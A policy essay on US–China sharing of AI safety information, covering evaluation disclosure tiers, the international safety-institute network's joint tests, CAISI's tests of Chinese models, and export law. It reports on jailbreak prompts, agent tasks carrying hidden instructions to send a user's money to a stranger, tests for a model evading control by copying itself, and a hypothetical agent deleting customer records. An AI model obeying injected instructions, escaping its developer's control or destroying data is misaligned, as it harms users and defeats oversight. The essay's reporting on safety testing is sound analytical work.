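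A larger group has been more optimistic about evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers from several countries, describes "areas of mutual interest", meaning information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. Its examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) keeps those examples and adds that companies and governments may find it in their interest to share risk thresholds, even with competitors. It also defines the areas more cautiously, as those where developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating".

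Both editions cite Bucknall and colleagues in support of the whole list, but they put evaluations among the areas where cooperation is harder. The two views are compatible if "risk evaluations" means only the less sensitive ones, but neither list makes that distinction.

The 2026 edition does show that people on both sides will put their names to the general idea. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Lab. Contributors included employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the edition was not an independent check on the framework, because some of the people who wrote the original paper also worked on it. Bucknall was a contributor, Yoshua Bengio was on the steering committee, and Sören Mindermann was one of the lead writers.

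Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, relied less on expert opinion. They went through 44 American and Chinese documents, a mix of government policies and company papers, line by line in the original languages and recorded which risks and remedies each mentioned. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, there was strong agreement on the need to tell users more about the systems they are using.

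This kind of evidence shows what the two countries could usefully discuss, but not what they could safely tell each other, because two governments can worry about the same weapon and be more secretive about it for that reason. The evidence is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI.

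### One biological test, from least to most revealing

A government institute that has tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon must decide what to tell a rival state. Developers face a milder version of this question whenever they publish their own results, and their answers are a useful starting point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of leading AI developers, sorts details into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted networks, and those to keep private. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests.

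The institute would reveal the least by disclosing only that it ran the test. This might prompt the rival to test its own models. It might also reveal something about the developer's models, because Guest and Williams point out that listeners may assume a developer who starts testing for a particular danger has a model that could plausibly pose it. That inference is weaker now that many leading companies have committed to testing for dangerous abilities regularly, and an institute would probably attract more attention by not testing a powerful new model.

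The next kind of information is the risk threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need further study or stronger safeguards. If both countries know each other's thresholds, they can at least agree on what would count as alarming. Sharing them carries little risk, since companies already discuss thresholds in public. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among companies on a core threshold. However, a threshold for a particular test means little by itself. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a test. A lower score is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score only means that the model needs more testing. A rival that received the 60% figure without this context could not use it to improve safety or to cause harm.

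The result is more sensitive. If the model crossed the threshold, the rival would have a reason to check its own models of similar strength and to tighten controls elsewhere, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. It would also learn something about what its adversary's AI can do. The Frontier Model Forum generally recommends publishing the main findings, but not when they point to a new threat or an exploitable weakness. It reports that some experts want more openness about findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But if an institute shares only reassuring results with a rival, the rival will be able to infer a worrying result the first time the institute says nothing.

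How much a result reveals also depends on what is already public. By 2026, according to Casper and colleagues, several developers were publicly reporting that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Repeating such an announcement to a rival government reveals nothing new.

A description of the general method would let the rival judge how much weight to give the result. The institute would state whether it used written questions, had experts probe the model, or ran a trial comparing people who had the model's help with people who did not. The rival would also need other details, such as which safeguards were active. If a model scored low because its safeguards made it refuse to answer, the test shows little about what it could do once someone had got around them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to report the active safeguards, the number of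 questions, how they graded the answers and how well humans did. More detail brings more risk, because a full description would help the rival measure its own progress towards the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum would publish the outline of a method but keep an in-depth account within trusted networks.

If the rival had the questions themselves, it could run the same test on its own models, and the two countries could compare scores directly. This is a large benefit, but the questions, and especially the correct answers, can contain hazardous knowledge. A developer could also train a model on them. That might teach the model the dangerous skill, or it might only teach it to pass the test, in which case the score would no longer show whether the model has the skill.

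There are partial solutions. McCaslin and colleagues accept a sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as long as readers can still tell how hard it is. If details are too sensitive to publish, they suggest that developers show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which would then publish a statement about them. Two rival states would need a body that both trusted, and neither is likely to accept the other's institute. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that can run a test while keeping its data private. Such environments might reduce the need for trust.

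The institute would reveal the most by sharing the techniques it used to draw out the ability, such as special instructions, extra training or additional tools. Without good techniques, testers can badly underestimate a model, and a rival that makes this mistake may release a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless. But a technique that improves a model's performance in a test usually improves its performance in general. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since built this instruction into their products.

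Experts disagree about sharing these techniques even when no rival state is involved. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe them in enough detail for readers to interpret the test. The Frontier Model Forum would share even a general description only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts would make it public. It suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours they spent. Guest and Williams add a strategic reason for secrecy. A government may prefer that its rival be unable to measure the rival's own offensive abilities, because it is hard to plan around a weapon of unknown strength.

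The published tiers are only a rough guide to dealing with a rival state, because they mainly address the risk that criminals and terrorists might learn from the questions how to make a weapon. A government that employs its own biologists would learn less from the questions than an amateur would, but it would probably learn more from the techniques, since it has companies that can apply them. The Frontier Model Forum lists "relevant government agencies" among its trusted networks without specifying which governments it means.

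The general method seems to be the most promising part of this test for technical-only cooperation. The earlier items are often already public, and the questions and techniques are probably too sensitive to send. An account of the method more detailed than the public one would help a foreign institute interpret results and design better tests, and it could leave out the dangerous biology.

Guest and Williams distinguish tests of offensive abilities, such as helping to make weapons, from tests of whether a model could evade human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not run. They consider the technical details of tests for evading control safer to share, because it is harder to see how a country would use that ability against an enemy. However, the same methods might help someone build more capable AI agents.

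### Weapon locks and the case for helping a rival

The argument for sharing more than this starts from self-interest. If a Chinese or American model helped someone start an epidemic, the disease would not stay in one country. Casper and colleagues make this point most strongly about open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The United States therefore has a stake in how well Chinese developers test such models before releasing them, and might do better to help with the testing.

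Supporters most often cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a nuclear weapon lock that the United States shared with the Soviet Union to make itself safer. The United States did not need anything in return. Economists call a party in this position a "privileged group" because it has so much to gain from a public good that it will provide the good whether or not anyone else contributes. Blomquist and colleagues apply the term to the great powers in AI.

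RAND attributes part of the success with the locks to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. American experts had much less contact with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing the technology with those countries even when there were good reasons to share it. RAND concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know each other now, even if they have nothing ambitious to discuss. Such contacts can outlast official ones, as they have in nuclear security. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed engagement between the American and Chinese governments on nuclear security, but that the two countries' experts met again in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the governments had opened together ten years earlier.

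The case against sharing is that very few AI safety techniques are like the lock on a nuclear weapon, which doesn't help anyone build a better bomb. A country that receives a technique for drawing out a model's abilities can use it to test the model or to improve it. If the country promised only to test, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise, because both kinds of work involve the same engineers and computers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for checking how a country uses its computing power are still at an early stage.

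Supporters of sharing can reply that Chinese researchers are very good and will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The lead may not be much longer than that, since Casper and colleagues put open-weight models, including Chinese ones, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If that is about right, secrecy can only delay a rival, and the United States would have to weigh a delay of some months against the chance of an accident in that time, without good figures for either.

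One way to decide particular cases is to ask whether the sender would still want the rival to have the information if the rival broke every promise about how to use it. The locks pass this test, as do most protocols and a warning about a flaw in a model that both countries use. Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities fail it, as do questions about biological weapons. Even the locks did not pass in every case. According to RAND, American policymakers decided against giving them to Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep those weapons closer to readiness for launch.

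## What do government AI safety institutes share, and with whom?

A government that wanted to describe its testing methods to a rival would probably do so through its AI safety institute. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, already exchange such information through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### A network without a treaty

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each takes part through its institute or an office that does similar work. They have no treaty but work from a short *Mission Statement* (2024), in which they "plan" to share research, test models together and help other countries do the same. The statement qualifies each of these plans with "as appropriate"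 or "where appropriate", so each institute decides for itself what to share.

The statement sets no conditions for joining. It builds on a declaration that China did not sign, from a summit in Seoul that May. But ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that Kenya was invited even though it had not signed the declaration either.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a closer focus on the science of measurement. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a more political reason for taking part. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,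 Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI wants to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim would make it awkward for a Chinese institute to take part.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026, when its members completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside testers who use existing sets of questions and let software, often another AI model, mark the answers. It recommends, for example, that testers decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, and that they compare the automatic marks with human ones on a sample of answers.

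The document leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and trials of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Governments need these tests to judge whether a model could escape control or help make a weapon. Leaving them out makes the document safe to publish, and a laboratory in Shanghai can use it as easily as one in Ottawa. Guidance on agents may come next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute.

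### Three joint tests

The Network has also published the results of three joint tests, which were meant to improve methods and not to rank models.

In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, partly on primary-school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on these problems Singapore's team first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while the British team got 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams shared their code and the model's raw output with one another, and found that their software picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how long the model could reason. After correction for these differences, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

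On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American team tested it and 73.3 when the British team did. This time the scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake.

If two rival governments exchanged only their scores, their results for the same model could differ by this much, and each could suspect the other of cheating. To find the cause, they would also need to exchange code and logs, which could do harm if the test were about biological weapons rather than school maths.

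The next exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts about topics such as privacy and violent crime, including some designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another AI model judged the responses, and then people at the institutes judged them again.

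Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and the tricks were the most effective way to get unacceptable responses. The AI judge was not reliable enough to use alone, since it disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the model gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the AI judge rated the response acceptable.

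The Cantonese testing shows what the Network loses by having no Chinese member. Around 90% of native Cantonese speakers live in southern and south-eastern China, but Canada's institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong and judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts no longer described any misuse by that standard.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Some of the fraud tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that required the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The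 tools only simulated these actions.

This part of the exercise covered nine languages and about 1,500 tasks, which seems to count every translation, because the English datasets contain only 158 tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a pass rate of about 40% in English. The better of the two agents reached 57% in its best language, while some results in the earlier test of conversation reached 99%. The exercises used different models and subjects, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but agents look harder to make safe. AI judges were also worse at assessing agents, and disagreed with people on 23% to 28% of cases.

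For the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models on public sets of hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could produce per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) made almost no difference. The agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

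The United States helped run the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either of the later exercises. Evidently, a founding member can remain a member without taking part in the practical work.

### What stays among the members

Most of what the Network has produced is public. The institutes took most of their tasks from public datasets, and Singapore has published the translated prompts from the language test online, along with the software that runs them. The reports describe the methods in detail but do not disclose which results belong to which model. They use only the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which protects the developers more than any state secret.

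The members have no common rule for sharing more sensitive work. In February 2026 they listed what testers should share as an open question, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED. The proposal would give trusted governments and testing networks more information than the public, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do. It would also give developers the details they need to fix their models. A tester who found a way around a model's safeguards could securely send the method to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members. Test questions about weapons would go only to vetted recipients who needed them, and testers would hold back a large share of any test set.

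Under this proposal, China's institutes would get the public version unless a member decided to trust them with more. The Canadian text doesn't mention China or define "trusted". In practice, membership of the Network would probably weigh heavily in deciding who is trusted.

Members also have bilateral agreements. Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026 to share information on new AI capabilities and risks, do joint research and support the Network's work, according to the Australian Government (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement could lead to staff exchanges. Sensitive information probably moves through agreements like this one, because an institute can tell one trusted partner things it would not tell nine. Such agreements do not guarantee access to the models themselves, and even the British institute lost access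 to some American models in 2026.

### China's counterpart

China has attended the international AI summits since Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it was not among the Network's founders. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings in San Francisco. The reason for China's formal absence is not public, but observers offered several explanations. The government may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and not being invited.

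In February 2025, at the Paris AI summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of eight existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not appear set up to test models itself. Its leaders had credibly claimed the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear.

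Some of the association's members do test models. In July 2025 CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign government that wanted test results from China would therefore have to deal with a body such as CAICT, and CnAISDA could at most introduce them.

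### Observer status and the objections to it

One proposal is to let selected Chinese individuals and organisations join the Network without admitting the Chinese government. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggests associate or observer membership for prominent individuals, university centres and organisations that do technical safety research. It acknowledges that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the government. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), published in a Chinese state newspaper just before the Network's first meeting, makes the argument for inclusion, which is that global rules for AI make little sense without a country that builds so much of it.

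Observers make no promises about their AI, so the common objection that China would not keep its word is a weak argument against giving it an observer seat, though it is a reason to be wary of a treaty. The former British prime minister Liz Truss raised this objection before the Bletchley summit, writing that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, as the South China Morning Post reported.

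The concern about who would take part is more serious. One of CnAISDA's eight members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works mainly on industrial policy. Singer and colleagues note that it also works with the military industry to put the products of joint military and civilian innovation into use. The IAPS proposal would avoid this problem by admitting, for example, a Tsinghua research centre instead of the whole association. But university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, so a sceptical existing member could still regard the centre as effectively part of the government.

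A Chinese observer at the three joint tests would have learned little beyond what the institutes later published. But the members might also talk less freely with an observer present, and hold the useful conversations under their bilateral agreements instead. China would then have observer status but not much more information than before. It could still help with the tests, as the trouble with Cantonese suggests.

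No Chinese body appears to have taken part since 2024. The lists of participants in the language and agent tests include none, and the July 2026 guidance names the same ten members as at the start. Contact has continued elsewhere, through the official dialogue between Washington and Beijing and at a closed-door evening that CnAISDA held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, with more than 70 participants. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), they included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, and science and technology diplomats. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, described his team's progress on automated safety tests. The evening covered the Network's usual subjects and included guests from several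 of its member countries, but it was held outside the Network.

### China's own organisation

Two days earlier, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement, also in Shanghai, to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China has a central role in WAICO, having proposed it a year earlier and launched it, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. WAICO is independent of the United Nations, though Guterres attended the ceremony.

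WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The United States, Canada, Britain and the EU's members stayed out, so at least half of the Network's members are outside WAICO. Fudan University (2026) lists seven more countries that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, bringing the total to at least 36.

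WAICO, unlike the Network, rests on a formal agreement between states, but its purpose is much less specific. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes that purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, and ensuring that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". That could cover anything from joint tests to building data centres. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) connects WAICO with Beijing's ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure. If WAICO starts to test models, American officials will have to decide whether they want observer status.

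### Routes that need no membership

Scientists can also compare evidence without belonging to either organisation. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, a review of published research chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the EU, backed the 2026 edition. The American government supported the first edition but not this one, although American researchers still helped to write it. The report gives governments a common account of the risks, but it contains none of their institutes' private test results.

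The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller meetings of senior scientists, who attend in a personal capacity. Bengio and Yao have both helped organise them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. An institute could use a red line like this to decide what to test for, but it would have to get the test itself from elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus, which has Chinese and American contributors, records similar agreement on research priorities.

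Governments also publish frameworks that anyone can read. China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It revises the country's classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards and ways to govern the technology, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A foreign institute can learn from the framework what Chinese officials worry about, but not how any particular Chinese model performs.

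### Testing a model without permission

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation by downloading it. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American institute, CAISI, published its test results about three weeks later. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI staff took the model from a public website and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers. They never used Z.ai's online service, so the company didn't have to agree to the test and couldn't watch it.

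CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's software. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did.

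Such tests can also check a foreign company's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than an older Anthropic model. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models and found it weaker than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

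CAISI also tests for things that Beijing would be unlikely to invite it to work on, such as censorship. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since it is an American agency that ranks Chinese models against American ones. Open weights also let a Chinese laboratory check CAISI's results by running the same model on the public parts of the test, though not on CAISI's private questions. Small differences in score are not always meaningful. For example, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the browser test in early July, and a joint British and American report gave it 24% later that month.

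That joint report was about Kimi K3, which Moonshot had put online on 16 July but did not plan to release as an open-weight model until the 27th. The British and American institutes published their findings on the 23rd, early enough to be useful before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

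China cannot examine the leading American models in the same way, because their developers keep the weights private. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of these models with some safeguards turned off, which presumably required the developers' help. Chinese institutes can download American open-weight models, but those are not the models that would worry them most.

Even a complete test of an open-weight model leaves out a good deal. CAISI warns that the model it tested might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, especially in tests of its safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards, so people could misuse the model more easily than CAISI's refusal tests show.

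Downloading a model also doesn't give testers the company's records. They can measure what the model does, but they can't tell from it which data the developer trained it on, what went wrong during training, or whether the company has a stronger model that it hasn't released. They learn about incidents, such as a customer using the model in a real attack, only if somebody reports them.

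## What may companies share under export law, and what happened when they did?

If an American company tells a Chinese institute what went wrong while the company was training a model, that can count as an export, even if the two sides only talk in an office in California. The company's lawyers will therefore check this before it shares anything.

### What counts as an export

Two sets of American export rules are relevant. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover civilian and dual-use products, including AI chips and models. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and anything else on the US Munitions List.

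The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part of the Commerce Department's rules, defines two kinds of export that matter for AI. The first is sending something out of the United States by any means. The second is the *deemed export*, in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company can release technology by showing it to someone or by describing it in writing or speech. For example, if a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the employer has exported it to China under this rule.

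The Commerce rules define "technology" fairly narrowly, as roughly the information someone needs to develop, make, use or repair a product. They do not restrict other information.

Most exports need no licence. Whether one does depends on what the company is sending, where it is going and who will receive it. The Commerce Control List sets out the sensitive items, and a company can usually send anything else to China without a licence. The main exception is for organisations on the Entity List, which American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Giving them even technology that is not on the Commerce Control List generally requires a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on the Entity List since May 2019, and the Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025.

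### Published information and fundamental research

The Commerce rules do not apply to published information, which anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Posting a paper on an open website counts as publishing it, and so does presenting it at a conference open to the interested public. The exclusion also covers drafts that an author intends to publish, so the author can send them to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers.

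In May 2019, a week after the government listed Huawei, the *Linux Foundation Statement on Huawei Entity List Ruling* (2019) relied on this exclusion. The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, explained that software its projects had published was outside the Commerce rules. Huawei's engineers could therefore keep using and improving the same code as everyone else.

The exclusion has exceptions, though. Since 2020, files that a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun have remained subject to export controls even after someone posts them online. The government could presumably write a similar exception for a dangerous AI technique.

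A second exclusion covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely among scientists. The researchers must not have accepted any restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so if a company lends a university controlled code for a project, the code stays controlled. The exclusion no longer applies once a company decides to keep a result to itself.

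A company may need a licence to tell one responsible foreign institute about a weakness in its model, but not to tell the whole world, because publishing the information doesn't count as an export. If criminals could exploit the weakness, telling only the institute is clearly better, but the law makes this harder than publishing.

### Sitting in a standards meeting with Huawei

Companies that write a technical standard together have to discuss unpublished ideas, often with competitors. After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List, American companies had to worry that anything they said in a meeting with its engineers might be an unlicensed export.

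The US government took five years to settle what American companies could share for standards work with Huawei and other organisations on its Entity List. It first issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let American companies work on 5G standards alongside Huawei, according to WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published*. In June 2020 it allowed them to release low-control technology to Huawei and 114 of its affiliates without a licence if they did so to contribute to a standard. According to *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Commerce Department wanted to keep Huawei's listing from shutting American companies out of important standards work. A 2022 rule authorised specified releases for standards work to organisations on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and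 the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) revised the permission again.

Under the present version, technology that a company releases for work on a standard is not subject to the Commerce rules if the participants intend to publish the standard and the technology is either low-control or one of a few named types, such as some encryption. American and Chinese companies could therefore agree on a definition of an AI incident, or on how to write an incident report. They could not use the permission to exchange the weights of a controlled model, because those weights are not eligible technology.

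The permission is a useful precedent because it lets American companies work with Huawei, which their own government considers a threat. But the companies had a strong commercial reason to lobby for it, since Huawei would have helped write the 5G standards with or without them. They seem unlikely to lobby as hard for the right to describe their own accidents.

### China's rules

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers sending controlled items abroad and Chinese citizens or organisations providing them to foreigners. The second provision works much like the American rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that need a licence to leave the country. In August 2020 the government added some AI technologies to it, including systems that recommend content to users based on their data.

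The rule that bears most directly on safety information, issued in 2021, requires companies to report security flaws in their software and network products to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, within 48 hours according to Moneyoval. The state learns of a flaw before most users do. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China, adds that many companies also voluntarily report flaws to a database run by China's intelligence ministry.

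The same regulation forbids anyone to disclose an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a serious flaw in Alibaba's software could tell Alibaba but not CAISI, the American institute. The regulation predates today's chatbots, and it is unclear whether a way around a model's safeguards counts as a flaw in a network product, though a cautious Chinese company would probably assume it does.

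### A paper, a briefing and a test

A published safety paper is the easiest of the three to share. An American company can post it, and a Chinese co-author can work on the draft, as long as the authors intend to publish what they exchange. If they cut a dangerous appendix from the paper and email it privately to a colleague in Beijing, the paper's exclusion from export controls does not cover the appendix.

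A private briefing about a model's failure is harder to classify. Suppose an American company's AI agent has deleted a customer's records, and the company describes the incident to a Chinese institute by video. Explaining how it traced the fault to its training process and then changed that process probably counts as sharing "technology", while describing what the agent did and how many people it affected probably does not. Even for the technology, the company might not need a licence if the technology was not on the control list and the institute was not on the Entity List. If the company was unsure, it could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion, but that would be of little help during an ongoing incident.

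Whether export law covers a foreign tester's access to a model depends on what the tester receives. A tester who visits the developer and reads its source code receives a deemed export. A tester who sends questions to the model over the internet gets only its answers, and the Commerce Department has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export of the software. This gives companies little protection, because the government can restrict remote access directly, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Mondaq calls that the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

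Sending the tester the model's weights is the most serious step. A rule from January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later it had not rescinded it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. A company that sent weights to a foreign institute without a licence would be relying on the department not to start enforcing the rule.

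### The Long March crash of 1996

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over before it cleared its launch tower, flew sideways for 22 seconds and hit a hillside. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates are as high as about 100.

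Within two weeks, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state-owned company that sold the launch, announced that a wire had broken in the inner frame of the rocket's inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that tracks which way is up. This was the third time in 38 months that a Long March launch with an American-built satellite had failed, and in March the insurers told Great Wall that they would not insure further launches without an independent review.

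Great Wall invited a senior Loral engineer, Wah Lim, to chair the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from elsewhere. The group met with four Chinese engineers in California in late April, and then with 22 in Beijing.

Loral had licences to launch the satellite but none to investigate a crash, and no government monitor attended either meeting. At the first, a Loral manager told the reviewers that they could ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss anything already public. State Department officials later said that the advice about public information was wrong. Under the arms rules (*22 C.F.R. § 120.50*), performing a "defense service" for a foreigner also counts as an export. An experienced engineer who uses an encyclopedia article to guide a discussion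 about a rocket may be performing such a service, even though simply handing over the article would not be one.

The reviewers thought that Great Wall's explanation did not account for all the data the rocket had sent back. In their report, they suggested two other places where the fault might be, including a part called the follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three. They also urged better quality control and raised concerns about the safety of people near the launch site. A Loral employee faxed Great Wall a draft on 7 May and the final version three days later, before any American official had seen either. A Defense Department analyst learned of the report from an article in a trade newspaper, and the State Department told both companies to stop.

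At the Beijing meeting, Great Wall had rejected the follow-up frame as the cause. About ten days after it received the final report, its engineers began testing the frame, and by October they had concluded that the fault was there. The following April they announced 44 corrective measures.

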